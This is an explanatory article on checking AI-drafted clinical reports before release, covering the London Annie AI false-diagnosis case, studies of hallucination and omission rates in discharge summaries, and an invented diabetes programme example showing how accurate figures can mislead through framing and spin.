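# Human review of AI-drafted clinical reports before they are sent to outside partners

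## What the reports are, who receives them, and where human review comes in

Hospitals, clinics and health programmes regularly report on their patients to people outside the care team. A ward sends a discharge summary to the family doctor, a diabetes programme sends its results to the insurer that pays for it, and a research site sends findings to the study's sponsor. Here, "outcome report" means any of these, whether it covers one patient or a thousand. The "partner" is the outside doctor, insurer, employer, sponsor or registry that receives the report and acts on it. Since about 2023, language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) have done part of the writing. Staff usually still check the draft against the source record (the notes, results and data tables behind it) before its release outside the organisation.

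A London case from 2025 shows how that check can fail. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, described a healthy man in his mid-twenties who received an invitation to annual diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. He assumed the letter was an administrative mistake. The next day, at a blood test he had already booked, a nurse asked him about the diagnosis, and they went through his file together. The entry that introduced the diagnosis was labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health, summarises incoming documents for general practitioners (GPs).

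The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left that out. It instead listed chest pain, shortness of breath, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", type 2 diabetes, and several medicines with doses. It gave the hospital's name and address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, called this a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser, who checks such entries, had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions. Another NHS worker thought slips like this were "fairly inevitable" when the AI summaries are so inaccurate. The two views are compatible. If Noble's account is right, the review found the error but failed at the separate step of saving the correction to the file.

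The error in the man's file could then lead to a screening invitation without further action by the practice. The English guidance *Diabetic eye screening*, updated in March 2026, describes an automated system that collects the details of people with a diabetes code from GP records every month and shares them with the local screening service. Annie suggests codes as well as summaries, so if a diabetes code went into the file with the false summary, the next extract would have picked it up. This is an inference, as Nolan wrote only that the invitation presumably rested on the summary. The reverse error also happens, even without AI. A collection of past incidents, also titled *Diabetic eye screening*, includes a GP practice whose incorrect codes kept a person with diabetes off the monthly extract. That error can do more harm than the worrying evening the man in London had, because a person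 who is never invited for screening can lose their sight.

### Reports on one patient and reports on a group

Discharge summaries and referral letters, like the London summary, each concern one patient. The reader is usually another clinician, who will probably see the patient and can ask questions. Tools that write these documents are already being sold or tested. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK regulator on software that turns speech into documents, gives the example of a product that drafts a discharge summary or letter from the patient's record for a clinician to review and edit. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, drafted the summaries for half of them, and the study was designed so that a clinician would review and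 edit each draft before sign-off.

Reports on a group have different readers, and payment often depends on them. PHTI's *Playbook on Performance Based Contracting* (2026), from a US institute that assesses digital health products, is a guide for employers and health plans that tie a supplier's fee to measured results. A supplier that writes the results report under such a contract also gains financially if the results are good.

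One American programme, ACCESS, produces both one-patient and group reports. It is a ten-year pilot in which Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for older people, pays organisations to manage chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, each organisation must send a patient's own doctor a care plan and baseline measurements at the start, a notice if the patient's needs change, and a summary at the end. The organisations also report outcome measures to Medicare over a 12-month care period, and HFMA's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective Scalable Solutions* (2026) notes that CMS evaluates the data twice a year. Payment depends on the overall share of patients who meet their targets, which CMS compares with a minimum that rises each year. These group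 results are sent as data through software interfaces, so no language model is needed to write them up. A drafting tool becomes an obvious choice when someone wants the same figures explained in prose for an employer or a board.

The third setting is research. A clinical study report sets out the methods and results of a trial, often from thousands of pages of data. The consultancy McKinsey claims that its work with the drug company Merck cut the time to a human-reviewed first draft from 180 hours to 80 and halved the number of errors, counting those in data, "messaging", citations, terminology and typography. Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* claims similar gains for another drug company, including review cycles cut in half. Both accounts come from firms that sell the service, and shorter review cycles could result from either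 cleaner drafts or lighter checking.

### How a model drafts from a source record

The first step is to gather the material. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, describes how, for a consultation, a microphone records the conversation, speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model receives the transcript, sometimes with parts of the patient's record. For a hospital stay, the input is mostly the notes, and for a group report it would be a table of results. The software adds an instruction, typically with headings to fill in, and sends everything to the model as one long text.

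The model then continues that text. It calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given everything that comes before. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation until the draft is complete. NYU Langone Health's *AI Model Makes Hospital Notes Patient-Friendly* (2024), which describes a test of the older model GPT-4, states that programs that work from probabilities can produce inaccurate summaries, so they are meant to assist people, not replace them.

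Suppose the source table gives an average of 7.9%, and the model has written "fell to 7." and must now produce the next digit. The table makes 9 by far the most likely, but the model could still produce 6, and the sentence would still read normally. This basic loop doesn't check the draft against the table or do arithmetic the way a spreadsheet does. Unless the surrounding software supplies the finished statistic or has the model calculate it in code, the model predicts an average the same way it predicts the words around it.

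"Health Hospital" may have arisen in the same way, since hospital letters have an address at the top and 456 Care Road looks like one. It could also have been sample text from a template. Without an explanation from Anima, both are guesses.

Developers can add more rounds of revision and checking before a physician sees the draft. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* covers a ten-week pilot at Stanford with 11 hospital physicians and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. Each night the system wrote a first draft from the patient's history, physical examination and latest note, revised it against the earlier notes in date order, ran cross-checks, and added citations. It then emailed the summary to the physician, who could use or ignore it. The system produced 1,274 summaries, and physicians used them in the final paperwork for 57% of 384 discharges.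 The extra rounds reduce errors but don't eliminate them, and physicians still flagged omissions and inaccuracies.

The reviewer sees even, well-organised prose in which sentences with no basis in the record look like all the others. A tired human author often leaves visible clues, such as a gap or a question mark in the margin. In the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, AI notes scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, this polish is why errors get past busy clinicians who only glance at a note before signing it.

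Reviewers can't tell whether a draft is accurate from how well it reads, so they have to check it against the source record. UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*, a second-hand account of a Stony Brook University study, reports that physicians preferred the model's summary for 95% of 60 long hospital stays and rated it more accurate and complete than the human-written one, though both versions contained errors.

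### Four roles, and what changes at release

All these arrangements have four roles. The drafter, here the model together with the people who chose its input and instructions, produces the text. The reviewer compares the draft with the source record. The approver authorises release, and the recipient reads the report and acts on it.

One person can be both reviewer and approver. The medical summariser in London apparently was, because the entry needed no approval beyond being saved. The Stanford physicians also filled both roles, and had the advantage of having treated the patient. The work on a group report is more likely to be divided among several people. An analyst prepares the table, someone in the programme team reads the draft, a medical director signs it, and a contract manager at the insurer receives it. A director who has never opened the table can authorise release, but can vouch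 for the figures only to the extent that the reviewer checked them. An organisation that promises "human review" may mean only that a director has signed the report in this way.

An error caught before a report is sent can be fixed with an edit. Once the report is sent, the recipient has a copy, usually without the source record to check it against, and may already have paid a fee or changed a treatment. HealthDay (2026), reporting on the spread of AI note-taking in American hospitals, describes safety researchers' worry that clinicians will miss errors and that future doctors will then rely on bad information. Even a simple correction makes work for others. When an English GP practice removes a diabetes code it entered by mistake, the patient drops out of the monthly extract, and the screening service has to ask the practice whether the absence is correct.

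Release is also easy to overlook. In the London practice, a diagnosis reached the screening service without anyone pressing "send". When an automatic extract reads the file, people can only stop an error before they save it. ACCESS is moving in the same direction. By July 2027, its organisations must join networks that let other doctors query patient data, including blood sugar results, directly from their own systems. A review scheduled for the day the letter goes out would be too late for any data such a query had already fetched.

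### An invented example: a diabetes programme

To illustrate the group case, an invented programme enrols 400 people with diabetes and reports to an insurer after six months. Its main measure is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Lower is generally better, and the programme's target is below 7.0%. The source record fits in a few lines.

| Item | Source record |
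|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | 400 |
| Patients with two HbA1c readings | 240 |
| Mean HbA1c of those 240 | 8.6% at first, 7.9% at the end |
| Patients who ended below 7.0% | 96 |
| Hospital admissions among all 400, six months before | 30 |
| Hospital admissions among all 400, six months after | 24 |
| Comparison group | None |

The model uses this to draft a short paragraph for the insurer. According to the draft, HbA1c fell "to 7.6%" and the programme "cut admissions by 20% and brought 40% of patients to target".

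The 7.6% is wrong, as the third line of the table shows. The other two figures are correct. Admissions fell from 30 to 24, a 20% drop, and 96 is 40% of 240. A reviewer who checks only the numbers would correct the first claim and pass the rest. It is harder to tell whether the insurer would then get a true picture of the programme, because that also depends on the words "cut" and "patients" and on the last line of the table. ACCESS, by contrast, randomly assigns a small share of people to a control group so that the agency can estimate what the programme itself changed.

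### How far evidence from summaries and messages carries over

Almost no published experiments test a report like the one in the example. Researchers have mostly studied discharge summaries, consultation notes and messages to patients, and it is unclear how much of what they found applies to a report on 400 people.

The same kind of model writes both documents by the same process, and in both cases a person with limited time reads fluent text and decides whether to trust it. So it is reasonable to expect unsupported statements, missing facts and overlooked errors in group reports too.

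The rates do not carry over to reports on groups of patients. They vary even within one kind of document. O'Kane and colleagues report that when different AI note-takers processed the same consultation, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent between them. Only three of the 57 studies they reviewed were dental, and they described applying the rest to dentistry as challenging because it has its own vocabulary and noisier rooms. A table of 400 patients differs even more from a consultation note. Unlike a discharge summary, it has denominators that can be wrong, and it is more likely to come with a claim that a programme caused a result. The reviewer of a discharge summary may also remember the patient and notice that a diagnosis such as tonsillitis is missing, but no reviewer will remember 400 sets of blood results.

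Review of group reports may be more or less reliable than the clinical studies suggest. It could well be more reliable for numbers, because a group report may contain only a dozen figures and an analyst can recompute each one exactly, which no physician can do for a narrative of a three-week hospital stay. For wording such as "cut admissions", the studies offer very little guidance either way.

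## Factual errors: false, invented and missing statements

The summary in the London man's file contained a false diabetes diagnosis and left out his tonsillitis. Both are factual errors, a term that covers statements the source record contradicts or does not support, and omissions of facts the recipient needs. Reviewers have to search for each kind differently, and researchers count them differently, so the error rates below are hard to interpret without definitions.

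### The kinds of error

A contradiction is a statement that disagrees with the record. A hallucination is a statement with no basis in the record, though it may still be true. If a model adds "come back if the pain gets worse" to an emergency summary, the doctor may well have said so at the bedside, but nobody wrote it down, so a reviewer cannot confirm it. An omission leaves out a fact the recipient needs. Spotting one takes some judgement, since a family doctor needs to know about a new heart medicine but not every blood pressure reading from a three-week stay.

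A model can make four narrower errors. It can expand an abbreviation into the wrong term, give a wrong number, give a wrong date, or drop the "possible" from a possible diagnosis. Most of these are also contradictions, but a reviewer has to look for each in its own way.

| Error | Source record | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "Severe" narrowing of the aortic valve | "Moderate" narrowing |
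| Hallucination | Nothing about a rheumatology appointment | Follow-up with rheumatology |
| Omission | Concern about a paracetamol overdose | No mention of it |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | "MS" in a heart clinic's note, meaning mitral stenosis (a narrowed valve) | Multiple sclerosis |
| Wrong number | Mean HbA1c of 7.9% at the end | HbA1c fell "to 7.6%" |
| Wrong date | Stop the blood thinner on 12 June | Stop the blood thinner on 12 July |
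| Loss of stated uncertainty | "Possible pneumonia, repeat X-ray" | Pneumonia |

The aortic valve example comes from *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), which collected physicians' comments on a summary tool in San Diego. The rheumatology appointment and the overdose come from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025). The other four examples are invented, including the 7.6% from the diabetes programme.

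Doctors can also state a suspected diagnosis as fact when they write summaries. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a blinded comparison of one-line summaries, quotes a reviewer on two summaries of the same patient, one by a physician and one by a model. Both said the patient had a clot in a large vein of the brain. His doctors had suspected one at first, but it did not appear on the final scan.

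There is much less evidence on errors in numbers, dates and abbreviations than on other kinds of error. Williams and colleagues sorted the ten inaccuracies they found in GPT-4's summaries into six categories, none of them specific to numbers, dates or abbreviations. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, 2026) used hospital notes from which the data team had removed the dates to protect patients, so its results can't show how often a model gets a real date wrong. This gap matters to anyone who sends out group reports, which consist largely of numbers and reporting periods.

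### How often drafts contain errors

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 450 consultation notes written by a model. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and rated 44% of those as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, the London company whose drafting software they were testing. The journal received the paper in August 2024, so the figures probably describe models from that summer or earlier.

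The same team found an omission rate of 3.45%, but this percentage should have a different base from the hallucination rate. A missing fact has no sentence in the draft, so it makes sense to count omissions against the source, here the conversation. Conversations are usually much longer than the notes about them, so if the 3.45% is a share of the conversation, omissions outnumbered hallucinations by more than the two percentages suggest.

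Williams and colleagues instead counted how many documents contained errors. They had the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo summarise the doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. They instructed the models not to add anything that was not in the note. Two emergency medicine residents then checked each summary against the note. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's were free of errors. Contradictions appeared in just 10% of GPT-4's summaries, but 42% contained a hallucination and 47% omitted something relevant.

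The 42% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. The hospital had blacked out parts of the notes to protect patients' identities, and GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps with plausible text. These additions account for 15 of the 48 hallucinations the study lists. Real records don't usually have blacked-out passages, but they do have empty fields and missing attachments, and a model might invent text for those too.

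Most of GPT-4's errors were minor. A senior physician rated each one for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. In the worst of these, GPT-4 filled in a blacked-out passage by adding vertigo "likely due to a stroke" when the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions, one of an emergency stroke alert and one of an eye pressure measurement.

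Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's IP Insights, a summary tool built into the record system, across seven hospitals. They split its summaries into small factual claims and checked them with a second AI system, which flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations. Each summary contained about 60 claims, so roughly seven were flagged per summary.

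The detector also makes mistakes, so a flag isn't proof of an invented fact. In the validation test, its results matched physicians' judgments on 96.95% of 295 claims and differed on about nine. If all nine were false alarms and the same proportion held elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9% than 12%. But the test covered only five summaries, too few to judge reliably how the detector performs on the other 671.

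The same evaluation found that the tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Some of the rest may have been repetitive or irrelevant, but it is unlikely that all of it was. When the tool summarized the same patient twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A reviewer who has approved one draft therefore has to start again if someone generates another.

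### From one sentence to a whole report

An error rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds small, but a report has many sentences. The chance that one sentence contains no hallucination is 98.53%. If each sentence is independent of the others, the chance that all 40 sentences of a report are free of them is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 40 times:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^40 = 1 − 0.553 ≈ 0.45

So about 45% of such reports would contain at least one hallucination. By the same calculation, about 23% would contain at least one major hallucination, since these occur at 44% of the overall hallucination rate.

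Errors in different sentences of a draft are probably not independent. The model builds on its own earlier text, so once it has written a false heart condition, it is likely to add a heart medicine. Errors can also share a cause. If a page is missing from the input, every sentence that should have drawn on it is at risk, while a short, tidy record may produce a draft without errors.

When errors cluster like this, fewer reports contain any, but the affected ones contain more. Suppose half of all reports had no hallucinations and the other half had twice the average rate. The average would still be about 0.59 per report, but the share of reports with at least one would fall from 45% to 35%. A reviewer who finds one hallucination in a draft should therefore be more suspicious of the rest of it.

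A rough comparison with the San Francisco emergency summaries suggests that the 1.47% rate can't safely be applied to other documents. GPT-4's summaries had a median of 235 words, or perhaps 16 sentences. At 1.47% per sentence, about 21% of the summaries should have contained a hallucination. The actual share was twice that, and the blacked-out passages explain only part of the difference.

Williams and colleagues found most hallucinations in the plan and in the section for other events, and GPT-4 invented details of specialist follow-up 11 times. The plan is also the part the next doctor is most likely to act on.

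### What human authors get wrong

People also write bad summaries. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research that found conventional reports were often incomplete or late. An organisation deciding whether to use a model needs to know how the model's errors compare with those its staff already make.

In a primary care study, GPT-4's summaries of patient records contained about as many inaccuracies as clinicians' summaries. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven GPs write 70 simulated patient records. In the winter of 2023–24, GPT-4 and a different GP each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three other GPs rated both versions with access to the full record, and noted 11 inaccuracies in the model's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.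 One of the 11 was a hallucination that the doctor had raised a patient's diabetes medication because of "worsening control". In the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not happened yet.

These records were short, with ten entries each. For real hospital stays of three to six days, physicians' summaries had fewer errors than the model's. In the second San Francisco study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians reviewed summaries of 100 stays without knowing who had written them. They found an average of 2.91 errors in each model summary and 1.82 in each physician's. The model was GPT-4, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and the analysis dates from July 2024. A typical error was equally harmful whether the model or a physician had made it. Because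 the model made more errors, its summaries scored higher overall for potential harm, at 0.84 against 0.36, though both scores are low on a scale that goes up to 7.

The Dutch results are consistent with this. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a teaching hospital in Groningen, where GPT-4o wrote one of each pair inside the record system in April 2025. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing who or what had written each summary. Both trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They disagreed on another 11.6% of the model's summaries, and both rejected nine (3.1%).

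In Groningen, the model scored similarly to the physicians on correctness but lower on completeness. Some of the missing facts may never have reached the model, because it received laboratory and scan results only if somebody had mentioned them in a note. The comparison also favoured the physicians, because their letters were final versions and nobody had edited the model's text.

In the Stony Brook study of November 2026, by contrast, reviewers preferred the model's summary in 95% of the 60 stays. UA.News reports that they found fewer missing details in the model's versions. The stays lasted 7 to 21 days, and long stays may favour a model because the doctor who writes the summary has so much to read and may not have been there at the start. Clinicians had also helped to design the approach around what the next doctor needs. HeadTopics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician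 Satisfaction At Stony Brook* reports that reviewers found no statistically significant difference in how severe or how likely the harm from errors was. A study of 60 stays could easily have missed a real difference.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. Kahl and colleagues classified the aortic valve error as "hallucination or erroneous information". Williams and colleagues would have called it an inaccuracy, because the correct value was in the notes, and they reserved "hallucination" for cases where the notes did not contain the correct value. Other researchers use nearly the opposite definition, applying "hallucination" only to statements that contradict the record. Two studies could therefore examine the same 100 drafts and report quite different hallucination rates.

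The unit being counted matters just as much. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, the Mount Sinai team counted claims, and Williams and colleagues counted summaries with at least one error. Only the last count gives the share of documents that need a correction.

The studies also differ in the length of the source record. For the emergency study, Williams and colleagues excluded the longest notes so that the text would fit into the older model, which left a median of about 800 words per note. The San Diego tool ran on GPT-4 as released in March 2023, which was limited to 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments) for input and output together. Of the physicians' comments, 27 concerned such technical limits. Newer models accept far longer records, so these limits should cause fewer omissions now, but a tool may still read only a fraction of the records, as with the 5.8% at Mount Sinai.

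The number of errors found also depends on who judges and how they look. In the Groningen study, the judges gave scores and a yes or no on trust, while the San Francisco residents checked ten sections of each summary for particular errors. People who search section by section will find more. In San Diego, ten physicians trying out a new tool typed in whatever they noticed. Only five comments mentioned hallucinations, which may reflect how hard the physicians looked as much as how well the tool worked.

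Even careful reviewers disagree. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a Swiss study, reports low agreement between the physicians who rated its drafts. Williams and colleagues report initial agreement above 90%, but most sections of a summary contain no error. Two reviewers can therefore agree most of the time and still disagree about many of the errors.

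Blinding reviewers to who wrote a summary can fail. In the primary care study, GPs correctly guessed whether a person or a model had written a summary 89.8% of the time, so any expectation that a model would be careless or thorough could have influenced their scores.

Some studies are also small. Goldsmith's final test at Imperial College London used GPT-4 on nine hospital stays, and reviewers judged seven of the nine clinical summaries accurate. They refused to sign one (11%), but with so few cases the true refusal rate could plausibly be between 2% and 43%.

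None of these studies measured a report on a group of patients, so their figures can't supply the expected number of errors in one.

### Searching for what is missing

A reviewer finds false statements by checking each statement in the draft against the patient's record. If the draft mentions a follow-up with rheumatology, for example, the reviewer looks for the appointment in the record and marks the sentence if it isn't there. This part of the review is done when every statement in the draft has support in the record.

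This method can't find omissions, because the draft has no sentence about the missing item to check. The reviewer has to start from the record, or from a list of what the recipient needs, and check whether the draft mentions each important item. In San Diego, missing information was the most common complaint, with 46 comments. One physician noted that the summary didn't mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised. Kahl and colleagues conclude that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations.

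Looking for omissions also takes longer. The GPs in the primary care study took a median of about seven minutes to read a record of ten entries, while GPT-4 wrote its summary in 16 seconds. A reviewer who reads the whole record loses much of the time the model saved, so it is tempting to check only what is in the draft.

It is also not enough to read only the notes that the tool used. If those are 5.8% of the record, a reviewer who reads nothing else will miss the same facts as the model. For a hospital stay, it helps to prepare a short list of items to check, such as diagnoses, changes to medicines, abnormal examination findings and results still awaited. Examination findings belong on the list because GPT-4 left some out in 20% of the San Francisco emergency summaries, more often than any other type of information.

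For a group report, the list should start with the patients. In the diabetes programme, 160 of the 400 patients did not have two HbA1c readings. The draft paragraph doesn't mention them, so a reviewer can check every figure in it against the table and still overlook them.

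## Framing errors: accurate statements that mislead

A framing error is wording or a selection of facts that leads the reader to a false conclusion, although each statement matches the source record. Once a reviewer has corrected 7.6% to 7.9%, every figure in the diabetes programme's paragraph matches the record. An insurer could still conclude, without support from the record, that 40% of the people who joined reached their target and that the programme prevented one in five hospital admissions.

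Reports on one patient can contain framing errors too. Suppose a discharge summary states that a man "has had no chest pain since starting the new tablets", but he took the first tablet only an hour before going home. The sentence is true, but his family doctor will probably conclude that the tablets work.

Framing errors can overlap with factual errors and omissions. A reviewer who reads "cut admissions" as a statement about causes could call it a factual error, because nothing in the record supports that claim. Leaving out the 160 patients without two readings is an omission, and it is also the reason "40% of patients" misleads. How the reviewer finds the problem matters more than its label. To find a framing error, the reviewer has to work out what the reader will conclude and compare that conclusion with the record, because comparing only the statements will not reveal it.

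A report can emphasise one result without misleading, since every report has to put something first. The programme can open with HbA1c if that is the main measure it agreed with the insurer. Simplifying for lay readers is also legitimate if it doesn't change the conclusion. A leaflet that replaces "HbA1c" with "average blood sugar" loses some detail but doesn't mislead. "The programme works for people with diabetes" is just as simple, but the record cannot support it.

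### Spin in research reports

Researchers who study how trials are written up call many framing errors "spin". *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) defines spin as reporting strategies, deliberate or not, that make a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. Framing errors also include accurate statements that make a programme look worse than it was. Some spin is not a framing error because it is false, as when one paper called its study prospective although the study looked back at old cases.

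*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) uses an established division of spin into three groups. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Group | What goes wrong | In the diabetes report |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reporting | The report omits results, or changes their order | HbA1c results for 240 patients, with no mention of the other 160 |
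| Unjustified interpretation | The conclusion goes further than the correctly reported data | "Cut admissions", without a comparison group |
| Unjustified extrapolation | The conclusion covers people or outcomes that nobody studied | "The programme will help all your members with diabetes" |

People wrote plenty of spin before language models could draft reports. Lazarus and colleagues examined 128 abstracts, published from 2011 to 2013, of studies that tested treatments without randomly assigning patients to treatment or comparison. Forty of the studies compared patients before and after treatment, as the diabetes programme does. The team found spin in 84% of the abstracts, and the most common kind was causal language, which appeared in 53%. In one before–after study of ten patients, for instance, researchers wrote that a drug "resulted in complete resolution of retinitis", an eye inflammation.

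The team also set a usable rule for identifying causal language. Words such as "effective", "improve" and "enhance" are causal, and so are phrases such as "this study shows that". A sentence that only reports an outcome alongside or after the treatment is not. Under this rule, "the programme cut admissions" is spin, while "admissions fell from 30 to 24" is acceptable.

### The diabetes paragraph, claim by claim

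The corrected claim that HbA1c fell to 7.9% holds for the 240 people with two readings. The other 160 may have dropped out, moved away or skipped a test, and people who stop attending may well be doing worse than those who stay. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the same problem in hiring. An employer sees only how the people it hired perform, so what it learns from them may not hold for the applicants it rejected.

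The claim about the target is weaker. The 96 people who ended below 7.0% are 40% of the 240 measured, but only 24% of the 400 enrolled. The table gives no result for the other 160, so the record supports only a range for the share of all enrolled patients who reached the target, from 24% if none of those 160 ended below 7.0% to 64% if all of them did ((96 + 160) / 400).

The word "brought" is also a problem, because the table doesn't show how many of the 96 people were already below 7.0% when they joined. If 20 were, the programme brought at most 76 people to target.

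The 20% fall in admissions, from 30 to 24, sounds larger than the same change expressed per 100 patients, which is a fall from 7.5 to 6.0 over six months, or 1.5 fewer admissions. Both versions are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether it stands for six admissions or six hundred. A difference of six could also be due to chance. If nothing had changed and each of the 54 admissions had been equally likely to have occurred in either period, a gap of six or more would turn up about half the time.

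Even a larger fall would not justify the word "cut", because there was no comparison group to show what would have happened to these patients without the programme. A single HbA1c reading reflects a person's usual level plus temporary influences, such as an infection, a course of steroids or a bad couple of months. A programme that enrols people because their reading is high will catch many of them at a temporary peak, and their next reading will tend to be lower even if the programme does nothing (regression to the mean).

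The size of the effect depends on how closely two readings from the same person agree:

expected second reading = population average + r × (first reading − population average)

Here r is the correlation between the two readings, which is 1 if the first predicts the second perfectly and 0 if it predicts nothing. If the people the programme recruits from average 7.8% and r is 0.8, a group selected for high first readings that average 8.6% would average 7.8 + 0.8 × (8.6 − 7.8) = 8.44% the second time, without any treatment. With r at 0.5, they would average 8.2%, and regression to the mean would account for more than half of the observed 0.7-point fall. Admissions can fall for the same reason if people tend to join soon after a hospital stay.

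Increasing enrolment to 4,000 patients would show the size of the fall more precisely, but the programme would still need a comparison group to learn the cause. Mukundan and colleagues explain that when two incompatible explanations predict the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is true.

A corrected paragraph could read:

> Of the 400 people enrolled, 240 had two HbA1c readings. Their average fell from 8.6% to 7.9%, and 96 of them ended below the 7.0% target (40% of those measured, 24% of those enrolled). Results for the other 160 are not included. All 400 together had 30 hospital admissions in the six months before and 24 in the six months after (7.5 and 6.0 per 100 people). There was no comparison group, so these figures do not show how much of either change the programme caused.

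This version is much longer than the draft. An author short of space could drop the rates per 100, but not the 240 or the last sentence. Replacing 40% with "only 24% of patients reached the target" would mislead in the other direction, because it would count 160 people with unknown results as failures. If the insurer's fee depends on this figure, the contract should specify which denominator applies.

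### How models change the strength of a finding

Most evidence on how models frame results comes from summaries of published research, so it applies only indirectly to outcome reports. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) used 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles to test how often ten models state a finding more broadly than the original text. Four of the models were already old when the paper appeared (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Claude 2). The other six, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

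The coders looked for three kinds of broad statement. One omits the numbers and refers to a whole category of people, another describes a past result in the present tense, and the third turns a finding into a recommendation. For example, one diabetes trial's conclusion was that dulaglutide, at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses and the time period.

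Across all models, the odds of a broad generalisation were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those by medical experts in the digest NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

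The 4.85 figure is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean the models generalised five times as often. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives about 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of summaries, so the models would generalise a little under three times as often.

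Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad generalisation to 1.90 times those with a plain request, but the effect differed between models. Among summaries of medical abstracts, the number with broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 in 100 for DeepSeek and fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A hospital that adds "be accurate" to its instructions should therefore test how this affects the drafts.

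These results measure differences in wording, and not every difference misleads. "The drug lowers blood sugar" is broader than "the drug lowered blood sugar", but both are fair if the evidence is strong. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this, and they did not judge whether the original conclusions were justified. The human summaries also came from experts writing for other experts, and a company's marketing department might have generalised far more.

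No direct replication on 2026 models appears to have been published. The nearest recent evidence, from a different task, is *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It had 14 models answer 222 invented clinical questions from four medical guidelines and support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but a second model judged that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the full-support figure was 75.6%. Much of the gap came from quotations that were too short. When the team searched the same guideline sections for better passages, full support rose to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 92.7% for GPT-5.4. The results show that a correct quotation beside a sentence is weak evidence for the whole sentence, though the study did not test summaries, and a claim without full support isn't necessarily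 exaggerated.

Models can also pass on framing that is already in their source. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin, and on versions from which an earlier study had removed it. On a scale of 0 to 10, the models rated the treatment's benefit to patients an average of 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points for human experts in the earlier study. The spin also carried over when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, although other models, not lay readers, judged this.

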